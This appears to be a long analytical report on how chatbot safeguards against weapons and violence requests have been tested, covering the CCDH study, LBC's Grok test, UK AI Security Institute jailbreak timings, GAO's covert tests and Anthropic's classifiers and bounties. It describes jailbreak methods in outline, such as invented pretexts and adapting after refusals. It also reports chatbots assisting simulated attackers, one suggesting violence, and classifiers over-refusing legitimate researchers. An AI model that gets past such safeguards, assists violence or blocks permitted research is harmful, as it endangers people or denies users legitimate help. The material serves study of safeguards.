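CCDH's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, says that Claude and My AI "consistently refused" to help. That is generous to Claude, which did not refuse in 23 of its 72 answers, although some of those may have contained nothing actionable. Claude discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its answers, according to ASIS International. It refused in a smaller share, so it seems to have sometimes urged the user to reconsider without declining the request.

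My AI refused most of the time and ChatGPT assisted most of the time, even though Snapchat, as Gizmodo points out, built My AI on ChatGPT's technology. The two products may have used different models, or Snapchat may have added stricter instructions for its young users. Discord's Clyde also raised the question of whether the supplier or the product's owner was responsible for the safeguards, and in My AI's case the owner's choices may have helped.

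Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, encouraged violence in some answers. In one, the chatbot suggested attacking an executive. A message that a filter had blocked the content appeared only afterward, so the user could still read the suggestion.

### Did the testers use a jailbreak?

The published accounts of the CNN and CCDH study describe no jailbreak. The testers didn't disguise their requests or invent an innocent reason for them, and their opening questions made a refusal more likely. By the definitions used here, the chatbots gave harmful answers because their safeguards never triggered.

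PBS reported that in an earlier CCDH study of what ChatGPT told teenagers about drugs and suicide, researchers got around refusals by claiming that the information was for a presentation or a friend. This was a very simple jailbreak. Since CCDH disclosed the pretexts in that study, it would probably have disclosed any it used in the later one.

This difference helps to explain why ChatGPT did well in one investigation and badly in the other. GPT-5 refused NBC News 20 times out of 20, even with a jailbreak, but ChatGPT assisted CCDH's imaginary attackers in more than half of its answers. A request for nerve agent instructions is suspicious whoever makes it, so a company can train a model or a classifier to recognise the subject. A question about where to find a building or buy a knife is suspicious only because of earlier messages, so the chatbot has to connect it with them to refuse it.

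A chatbot that refuses too readily would turn away people with innocent reasons for asking. Most people who ask about knives want to cook, and many teenagers ask about school shootings because they are frightened of them. The published accounts don't mention any comparison with innocent conversations. Without one, a chatbot that refused every question would have scored best, so the study can't show whether Claude recognised danger better than the others or was simply more cautious. One of Claude's refusals listed the earlier questions that had raised concern, which suggests that it was at least sometimes responding to the pattern of questions.

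CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told AFP that the technology to prevent this harm exists and that the companies lack the will to use it. Claude's results partly support his first claim. The second is harder to establish by testing chatbots' answers, because it concerns the companies' motives.

### How the companies answered CNN and CCDH

Meta said it "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified". Microsoft said it had made fixes to Copilot (also reported in MobileSyrup's *ChatGPT, Gemini, other chatbots help users plan violent attacks*). Google and OpenAI said they had already introduced newer models (also reported in Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers.

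A disclaimer that a character is fictional does little to address a real suggestion to hurt someone. The replies from Meta and Microsoft are more useful because both companies acknowledged that something was wrong. Outsiders would need to repeat the test to find out whether the fixes worked.

Google also argued that its chatbot had provided nothing a person couldn't find in a library or on the open web, according to a fuller version of the AFP story in LexisNexis (2026). This is a fair argument about uplift for maps and shops. But a librarian who had just heard a boy talk about revenge on his classmates would probably not help him find the school. The study tested whether chatbots would show similar judgement, and Google's argument doesn't address that.

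Some coverage made the findings sound worse than they were. MobileSyrup opened its article by stating that many popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, "encourage" teenagers to commit violent attacks. CCDH singled out Character.AI for actively encouraging attacks, but found that most of the others assisted users and failed to discourage them.

The study also only partly concerns the hazards covered in this report. Many of its requests were about firearms, knives or locations, and only the bombing scenarios came close to instructions for making a weapon. Its figures therefore shouldn't be combined with NBC News' to measure how often chatbots explain how to build bombs.

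### LBC and Grok, January 2026

LBC, a British radio station, tested whether Grok would give out information on chemical and biological weapons. In less than five minutes, its reporters obtained instructions for making ricin and two toxic gases, as well as information about anthrax. They tried to get the same results from other popular chatbots and failed. Henrys's article on the test, *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons*, mentions the British regulator Ofcom's newly announced investigation of Musk's social network X, which dates the article to January 2026.

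Grok did have some safeguards. When LBC asked about producing anthrax, Grok replied that biosecurity regulations restricted detailed instructions, and it tried to steer the conversation towards safer topics. LBC then found it "surprisingly easy" to get past such refusals. Henrys doesn't explain how, but getting past a refusal is a jailbreak in the strict sense.

This is a change from February 2025, when Grok 3 seems to have had few safeguards to bypass. xAI had evidently trained Grok to refuse or added a filter, but these safeguards were still weak. Grok had also declined NBC News' weapons questions about three months before LBC's article. xAI might have changed the model in between, but the simpler explanation is that LBC used a different approach.

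LBC doesn't report how many requests it made, how many Grok refused, or which other chatbots it tried. Its result is good evidence that a reporter could get dangerous material from Grok quickly, but much weaker evidence that Grok was the worst of the major chatbots. Cisco's figures from May 2026 give some independent support for ranking Grok low, since a Grok model did worst of the five in Cisco's longer conversations.

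The specialists LBC consulted disagreed about how much the answers mattered. Lennie Phillips, who investigated chemical attacks in Syria for the international chemical weapons watchdog, thought that Grok widened the pool of potential users and made them less likely to be caught. James Milnes, a former NATO specialist, said that most of the knowledge had been public for years and that intent, materials and practical competence were still the main constraints. Alexander Ghionis, a researcher at the University of Sussex, said that a fluent and confident description can make an unrealistic plan feel within reach. This can affect journalists as well as would-be poisoners.

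The British government called the findings "deeply concerning", raised them with xAI and said it expected immediate action. xAI and X sent LBC an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies" but gave no comment before publication.

### Withheld prompts and outdated models

NBC News was right to withhold its prompt while the weakness remained. As a result, though, outsiders can't check the percentages, judge how hard the prompt was to think of, or repeat the test on a later model.

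Sending the findings to the company reduces this problem. OpenAI had the information to challenge NBC News and chose not to, which makes the result more credible. A refusal to comment is less informative. For instance, readers cannot tell from xAI's automated email whether the company had looked at LBC's findings.

Chatbots also change faster than newsrooms can publish their test results. At least two months passed between the end of CNN's tests and the study's release, and by then Google and OpenAI could say they had moved to newer models. Developers often respond to such tests this way, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. They also insist that the answers do not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to do harm.

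It is fair to object to using old figures to describe a current product, but that objection doesn't establish that the new product is safe, and later tests in 2026 gave reason for doubt. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models failed a safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, although that figure depends heavily on where the testers set the pass mark.

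A reporter for Mother Jones (2026) tested ChatGPT on 14 April, about a month after OpenAI told CNN about its newer model. Using a free account, the reporter pretended to plan a mass shooting in a conversation that lasted about 20 minutes. ChatGPT resisted at first, then gave extensive advice after some pushing. It eventually stopped cooperating, when its safeguards seemed to start working again.

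## Tests by government bodies

AI companies sometimes let government testers examine unreleased models and their safeguards, while reporters can test only what a company offers the public. The UK AI Security Institute often works with companies this way. In 2026 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, instead tested four chatbots in secret. Its tests provide an official check on whether the failures of 2023 to 2025 have continued.

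### How the UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards

The Institute has tested AI systems since November 2023 and had tested more than 30 by December 2025, when it published its trends report. Until then it had shared its results mainly with companies and within government, according to its summary of the report, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute pose as attackers and try to extract answers that violate the policy of the company that made the model. Using the company's own rules to define failure makes it harder for the company to object to the standard. For its main comparisons, the institute had experts look for a universal jailbreak and recorded how much work they needed to find one that made the model comply with a large share of harmful requests.

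Every system failed, so the time it takes to jailbreak each one is more useful to readers than a simple pass or fail.

One company gave the British government unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. Anthropic let British and American government researchers test its classifier system and Claude at different stages of development. The tests uncovered a new universal jailbreak and several prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

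A model without guardrails gives testers answers to compare with those they get by jailbreaking. Inside knowledge may also help them find a weakness sooner than an equally skilled criminal would. The Institute's times could therefore be shorter than an outside attacker would need.

### From 10 minutes to 7 hours

The trends report compares how hard it was to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a weakness in one system that was already public. Testers had to develop a new universal jailbreak for the other, which took more than 7 hours of expert work, about 40 times as long.

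The Institute credits the progress to extra layers of protection, including OpenAI's newer safety training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and more work to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. This progress is good evidence that a company can, with effort, make its chatbot much harder to jailbreak.

The size of the increase is less certain. The expert used a published weakness in the easier system, and discovering a new one might have taken an hour or an afternoon. The comparison also covers only two systems, so it doesn't show a rate of improvement for the whole industry.

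A government or a well-funded group could easily pay for seven hours of work, but most people who type a dangerous question into a chatbot couldn't do that work themselves. The Institute predicts that a novice would need far longer, which is very likely true, but it did not measure this.

The better safeguards made a jailbreak harder to find, but once the testers had both jailbreaks, they worked about equally well. If an expert posted online a jailbreak that had taken seven hours to find, a novice could copy it in a minute and use it until the company noticed and blocked it. Fixing jailbreaks quickly is therefore an important part of the defence.

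### Why protection is uneven

The 40-fold increase was in biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it reflects safeguards close to their best. The UK AI Security Institute found much less progress elsewhere.

Companies' systems vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks, even on the same biological requests. Some recent systems failed against basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others resisted specialists for many hours. The Institute attributes most of this variation to how much effort each company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which products it chooses to protect most strongly. The gap that NBC News found between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini fits this explanation.

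Protection also varies by subject within a single model, partly because some classifiers look for only one kind of harm and partly because companies find it easier to block subjects with few innocent uses. Few people would notice if a chatbot refused to discuss making a virus more dangerous, but many engineers would complain if it refused to discuss the electrical grid. The Institute's seven-hour result therefore doesn't show that getting bomb-making instructions from a chatbot would take nearly as long.

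### Why nobody can patch a downloaded model

When a company hosts a model, every question passes through computers the company controls. If a tester reports a jailbreak, the company can adjust a filter or retrain the model, and every customer gets the repaired version.

The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version but can't delete the copies on other people's computers, and anyone who wants the old model's answers has good reason to keep their copy. An attacker may not even need a jailbreak, since removing the model's refusals takes few resources.

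Experts at the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke open-weight models in far less time than the best-defended hosted ones. But they jailbroke some poorly defended hosted systems about as quickly as the open-weight ones. Hosting a model lets a company fix weaknesses but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Hosted models can have a milder form of the same problem. Some companies let customers train these models further on their own examples, which the Institute warns may create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

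Developers could try to avoid the patching problem by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The Institute reports early evidence that removing certain sources can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones. It is still unclear how precisely developers can separate the two in practice.

Open models are only four to eight months behind closed ones, according to external data the Institute cites, so the time to find a solution is fairly short. Once a closed model can help with something dangerous, people may be able to download a similarly capable model within a year. Good safeguards on the closed model would then mainly delay misuse. The Institute considers this delay valuable because governments and others can use it to strengthen their defences.

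### Why a more capable model isn't reliably safer

The UK AI Security Institute examined whether more intelligent models are harder to trick. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of difficult science questions, with how often a selection of attacks succeeded against them. The attacks came from a public competition in which people tried to make AI agents (models that carry out tasks as well as answering questions) misbehave. The Institute studied the competition with the company Gray Swan AI.

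A chart can show each model as a dot, with its science score on the horizontal axis and the success rate of attacks on the vertical axis. If more capable models were reliably safer, the dots would lie close to a downward-sloping line. R² measures how closely the dots follow a straight line. It is 1 if every dot is on the line and 0 if the line doesn't help predict where the dots are.

The Institute's R² was 0.097, so differences in science scores accounted for slightly under 10% of the variation in robustness. Guesses of how often attacks would succeed, if based on each model's science score (a measure of capability), would have a typical error only about 5% smaller than if they used the average for every model (√(1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.95).

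The Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that the classifier monitoring it can't.

The R² comes from attacks on agents across many kinds of harm, so it is only indirect evidence about weapons questions. The relationship is weak across all companies but could be stronger within a single company's products, as NBC News' results for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini might suggest.

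### GAO's covert tests in spring 2026

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked GAO to describe how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) summarises an interview in which GAO official Kevin Walsh explained that the agency normally reviews the work of government, so covert tests of private products were somewhat unusual for it. GAO finished its report in October 2026 and released it on 18 November.

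GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most popular chatbots in April according to usage statistics. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. Investigators ran the test once with each chatbot, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

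The investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's detailed commentary on GAO's report, they started with prewritten prompts from academic studies, a US standards agency and the research organisation MITRE. When those prompts failed on all four chatbots, the investigators improvised, basing each new message on the previous answer. They planned to stop a test when the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without success.

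All four chatbots produced such information in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged that it was enough to plan and carry out an attack.

These were jailbreaks in the strict sense, because in every test GAO triggered safeguards such as refusals, removal of information or account suspension, then got around them with common techniques. The failures of 2023 to 2025 therefore continued into 2026, at least for bombs and attacks on infrastructure.

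The failure of the prewritten prompts is some evidence of progress. In the UK AI Security Institute's easier test, a publicly known weakness was enough to defeat the safeguards in 10 minutes. GAO's investigators also began with published material, but it failed and they had to come up with something else. Companies may have become better at blocking known attacks without becoming much better at resisting a person who adapts.

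### What the safeguards caught

Many of the investigators' messages didn't get them what they wanted. In an interview, Walsh said GAO had spoken with one company whose representatives had looked at more than 300 prompts. According to FedScoop, the model gave benign answers to about a third, refused a third, and redirected the user towards something less harmful in the remaining third.

The company was probably OpenAI. According to Brinsa, it told GAO in a letter that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy. That is a failure rate of only 0.9%, but GAO still obtained information it considered sufficient for an attack.

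Both findings can be correct. The three bad answers may have contained the essential material, or the investigators may have assembled a plan largely from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable. Outsiders can't tell which, because GAO has rightly kept the prompts and answers secret. The low failure rate, like Moonshot's "high refusal rate", is not very reassuring, because if all 325 answers came within the 12 hours, each took the investigators only about two minutes on average.

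A company that monitors its chatbot should also have a good chance of noticing such a long and suspicious conversation. One company suspended GAO's account, but only after its chatbot had provided the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Parts of the chat history also disappeared from at least one other chatbot, and GAO couldn't determine whether a safeguard or an error had removed them.

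### Why GAO's results don't rank the chatbots

GAO labelled the chatbots A to D and didn't reveal which company made each one. Even with the names, the results would be a poor basis for a ranking, because GAO tested each chatbot only once, on a single scenario. A chatbot that helped with the grid scenario might have resisted the bomb scenario, or the reverse. FedScoop reports that Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, which is reasonable, although the anonymous labels limit how much readers can compare them.

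Four successes out of four also leave considerable uncertainty about how often such attempts work. If a persistent investigator had only a 47% chance of jailbreaking each chatbot before the deadline, GAO would still have succeeded all four times in about 1 case in 20. The tests show that each chatbot could fail under these conditions, but they can't show that it usually would.

### The companies' objections

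The companies conceded that people can extract dangerous information from their products. Their most important objection, reported by Raw Story, was that GAO had no control group, so it couldn't show whether a search engine would have provided the same material. GAO could have tested this by giving similarly skilled investigators the same task and time, but only a search engine.

GAO accepts part of this argument, acknowledging on its summary page that the information "wasn't new," but it says the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The hours were observed in the tests, but the weeks or months are only an estimate, however plausible it seems, because there was no control group. The objection therefore weakens any conclusion about uplift, but not the evidence that the safeguards failed. All four chatbots tried to withhold something, and GAO still obtained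 what it wanted.

SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used a paid American account, and said such accounts have a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. This is partly reasonable, because a payment gives a company more information about its customer, but a subscription is cheap and an attacker can buy one just as easily. According to Brinsa, the investigators began with free accounts and later paid for three of the four services to get higher usage limits.

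Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, according to Mascaro (2026) in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. It said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, but these may not have included every prompt and answer. A company that can't see the whole conversation will find it harder to challenge the result or fix the problem.

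Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said they had improved their products since the spring. Google and OpenAI had responded similarly to CNN's findings. In both cases, outsiders can't confirm the improvements without new tests, but the UK AI Security Institute has shown that large improvements are possible within six months.

### GAO's own caveats

GAO warns that the time needed could vary with factors such as the topic and the user's experience. Twelve hours is therefore an upper limit for these four tests, not an estimate of how long a typical person would take.

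GAO calls a plan "viable" if a person could probably carry it out with the information provided, even if the attack might fail, Brinsa explains. GAO couldn't verify every step because of safety and time constraints. GAO also found mistakes during site visits, such as roads in the wrong place, according to Mascaro.

### What specialists and generalists can each show

The UK AI Security Institute and GAO both concluded that determined people can get past current safeguards, but they tested quite different things.

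| | UK AI Security Institute | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the testing | Experts in breaking AI safeguards | Investigators posing as ordinary users |
| Companies' role | Worked with the testers | Did not know about the tests |
| Subject | Mainly biological misuse in the comparison of times | A bomb and an attack on the electrical grid |
| What counted as success | A jailbreak that worked across many requests | Information sufficient to plan one attack |
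| Time needed | From 10 minutes to over 7 hours | Under 12 hours for each chatbot |

The times in the last row aren't comparable, because the Institute's experts were looking for a method that would work on many biological questions, while GAO's investigators spent part of their time on the ordinary questions that go into any plan. The fact that GAO's investigators took longer doesn't show that the chatbots they tested were better protected.

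Specialists can judge the strength of a defence better than beginners can. If an expert needs seven hours to succeed, the safeguards have blocked many good attempts, whereas a beginner might fail because the attempts were poor. The Institute can also repeat its tests on new systems and help companies fix the weaknesses it finds. But its results can't show how a company would treat an unknown customer, because the companies know who the testers are.

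GAO's covert accounts were better for that purpose. Its investigators used the products as sold, with usage limits and account bans, and continued until they had something an expert could check. This also makes their result easier for Congress to understand than a compliance rate.

The investigators, though, were professional researchers pretending to be inexperienced. They had published prompts to start from and specialists to consult, including a bomb squad commander. A real beginner might give up after the first refusals. The Institute has studied novices separately, but that research covers how well they do scientific work with a model's help, not whether they can jailbreak one.

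Hassan is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans an early hearing on AI risks. She also wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards, according to Raw Story. Every system the Institute has tested would fail if "adequate" meant that nobody could ever get past the safeguards. A more practical standard would require safeguards to withstand a minimum number of hours of expert effort, provided that independent testers set the tasks and repeated them after each major update.

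For biological weapons, such a standard would have to rely on the specialists for now. GAO's tests didn't cover biological weapons, so its results don't show whether a patient customer could get past safeguards like those that took the Institute's experts more than seven hours to bypass.

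## The companies' own contests and added safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute partly credited classifiers with making biological jailbreaks slower to find. Anthropic has published how it built its classifiers and has repeatedly invited outsiders to break them, with mixed results.

### How written rules become a filter

Anthropic named its Constitutional Classifiers system after the "constitution" it starts from, a list in ordinary language of what the chatbot may and may not discuss. For example, the rules permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, according to the company's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

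A language model then writes many imaginary questions and answers under each rule. Anthropic has these translated, reworded and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise a forbidden subject in unfamiliar wording. It also adds harmless questions from a contractor, because a classifier trained on too few harmless examples might learn to block anything that sounds like chemistry.

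Anthropic trains two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's input. The other checks the chatbot's answer after each word or part of a word and estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more innocent conversations, so the number of attacks a classifier blocks means little without its rate of false alarms.

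The method also makes the filter fairly easy to update for new dangers, because Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain without waiting to collect real attacks.

### The bounty programme that nobody won

In August 2024, Anthropic announced a bounty for breaking its next safeguards. At the time, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

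Anthropic invited 405 people to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten of the forbidden CBRN questions they were given, with a prototype of the classifiers guarding the model. The top reward was $15,000. About 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on the task over two months, but nobody succeeded.

The 3,000-hour figure is the cautious end of an estimate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper on the system, gives a mean estimate of 4,720 hours and a 90% range from 3,242 to 7,417.

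Participants extracted some harmful information. Nine of their 113 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No report matched that model's full detail on more than five questions. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, nearly all of it for partial results.

Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success is much less useful than it sounds, because making a weapon takes many steps. Their best participant got fully detailed answers to six questions, or 60% of them, across all of that person's reports. Suppose an attacker had the same 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise got only partial information. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all *N* steps would be 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They offer this model as an illustration. Real steps are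 not independent or equally hard, and an attacker needs the chatbot only for the steps that books and websites don't explain.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a mistake in the surrounding software, which let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged the answer. They didn't count this against the classifier, but a criminal could still have exploited the mistake.

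The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. Blocking so many harmless conversations also makes it much easier to withstand thousands of hours of attack.

### Ten thousand automated attempts

Anthropic then built a cheaper version that raised far fewer false alarms and covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, the company generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

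The classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic measured refusals on 5,000 real conversations, so the increase was about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

Anthropic included many of the most effective known attacks and, according to Sharma and colleagues, removed prompts that failed even on a model without refusal training, so the 86% doesn't mean that most people who try to jailbreak Claude succeed. The 4.4% is equally hard to apply to a real attacker, because the test used a fixed list of prompts, while an attacker can react to a refusal, as GAO's investigators did.

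Automated tests are better for comparing two versions of a defence under identical conditions, and here they showed a very large difference. Sharma and colleagues also kept some attack techniques out of the training data, so the classifiers weren't just recognising examples they had already seen.

### A week of public attempts

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a version of Claude with added safeguards. The demo had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The 339 people who cleared the first level spent a total of about 3,700 hours and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the system.

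Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one participant's jailbreak universal and another's borderline. The other two participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Whether it takes one jailbreak or several matters for measuring a defence, but not to someone who only wants the answers. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000.

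According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

Anthropic gives two reasons why the demo was easier than real misuse. First, an automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a weapon could find out only by following the instructions, which takes far more time and skill. Second, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. It says that in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and close the gap those users had found.

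The company's data support the first reason well. Even participants who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of grading. Without a grader, a person would have had little idea which of those attempts was right. The second reason depends on how quickly Anthropic would have noticed, and the only account suspension in GAO's tests came too late.

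The demo was harder in one respect than real misuse because it ended after a week. Four people finished in the last two days, so a longer demo would probably have had more winners.

The winners' answers were also less complete than an unguarded model's, averaging 4.8 points for detail over the eight questions, against 7.0. But Anthropic acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as they had enough points to pass, so their scores are a poor guide to how much detail they could have obtained with more effort.

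### Stronger protection for biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Constitutional Classifiers switched on. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for protecting more capable models, requires stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or use CBRN weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company added the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, and because it wanted to practise running them before it needed them. It hadn't established that the model had reached the threshold.

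The new classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic says the measures aren't meant to stop jailbreaks that work on a single question, or to address harm unrelated to CBRN. They therefore didn't cover ordinary explosives, and they didn't cover GAO's bomb and power-grid scenarios unless Anthropic had widened the scope by 2026. So GAO's success with Claude is weak evidence about how well these classifiers work.

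Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because it expects a would-be weapon maker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It admits that someone might instead get a useful plan in one short session and carry it out alone, and says its protection against that kind of misuse is weaker.

OpenAI issued a similar warning on 18 June 2025. It expected coming models to reach "High" capability in biology, its term for models that could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risk. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that neither 99% nor even "one in 100,000" would be good enough and that the company needed "near perfection" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*).

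Anthropic has published a prediction that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. One day in five would be 73 days a year.

The two companies' positions are closer than these statements suggest. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Heidecke was including the people who monitor accounts and would have to catch whatever the automatic filters missed. Anthropic also relies on monitoring, and it expects most working jailbreaks to make Claude's answers worse. Still, Anthropic's estimate is more useful to outsiders because future events could prove it wrong.

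### Repairing a known weakness

Anthropic's estimate depends on the company fixing jailbreaks quickly. When someone reports one, the company can have a language model write many variations of it, then retrain the classifier to block them all.

Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty programme, split into an earlier and a later half. After the company trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier attacks, the success rate of the later ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. Anthropic expects to fix many weaknesses within ten days but allows weeks or months for attacks that need an entirely new defence.

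This is a much better position than the one OpenAI described when it told Amadon that safety flaws were not discrete bugs it could directly fix. But the result probably overstates how well the method works, because the same group wrote both halves of the data and many of the later attacks would have resembled the earlier ones. Anthropic says the technique works less well on attacks unlike those in its training data.

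The repair also raised the rate of false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic hoped to reduce it by training on more examples of harmless biology.

### Paying for reports

The main argument for paying people to report jailbreaks is that a company can fix only the ones it knows about. Anthropic (2025) opened a second bounty in May, shortly before it released Opus 4, and made it a continuing programme at the launch. The company also began to accept reports of biological jailbreaks found on social media and other public forums. OpenAI followed in July with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), for a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and later made similar offers for its main models.

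| Announced | Company | System | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Prototype classifiers | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 | $50,000 |

Anthropic now pays up to $35,000, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. In 2025, when the maximum was $26,000, it calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. That compares well with most legal work, but the figure doesn't account for people who spend 50 hours and find nothing.

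Rising rewards could mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, that the companies worry more about them, or that the companies want to outbid other buyers. OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward without saying whether anyone had won the earlier rewards.

Participants in both companies' programmes must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's rules forbid them to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. The case for secrecy is weaker once a jailbreak is fixed, and the rule keeps the public from knowing how many universal jailbreaks outsiders have found.

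### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, the two companies ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. A rival has a stronger motive than the maker to find faults, although two companies that publish together also have some reason to soften their criticism.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. Part of the difference came from OpenAI's automatic grader, and in one scenario the Claude models did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for the grader's mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved best among OpenAI's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse.

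The o4-mini model did well in OpenAI's tests and poorly in Anthropic's, most likely because the tests measured different things. A model can be good at spotting tricks and still comply too readily with direct requests. Its resistance to tricks also depended on the trick. NBC News' jailbreak usually worked on o4-mini but failed on Claude.

Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models for the exercise. The results therefore reflect what the models had learned in training and can't be used to rank the finished products. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, because each company knew its own models far better than the other's.

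Anthropic expects joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

### Newer classifiers in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a replacement for the first system and reports further tests of the old one, this time protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7. In 695,000 queries, testers found 13 high-risk weaknesses, meaning attacks that got harmful answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of these were universal jailbreaks, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

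The new system works in two stages. The first uses little computing power to check signals inside Claude as it processes a conversation. If something looks suspicious, a stronger set of classifiers examines the question and the answer together. The first stage can err on the side of flagging too much because it only passes conversations to the second stage and doesn't refuse them.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the computation required, down from 23.7% for the old system, and refuses 0.05% of harmless traffic, down from 0.38%. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to jailbreak it and found one high-risk weakness but no universal jailbreak.

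Testers found high-risk weaknesses just over a quarter as often per attempt as they did with the old design, but luck could explain some of the difference. At the old rate, they would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The drop in refusals is more certain, because Anthropic measured the refusal rate over a month of real traffic.

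Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Who pays for stricter filters

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one conversation in 2,000, and most people who use Claude for emails or homework will never notice it. The refusals mainly affect people whose work resembles weapons research. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions than in general traffic, and the 21.5% rate in Anthropic's repair experiment suggests how common they can be in advanced biology. When Claude refused requests from disease-control researchers during the hantavirus outbreak, the delay could have mattered.

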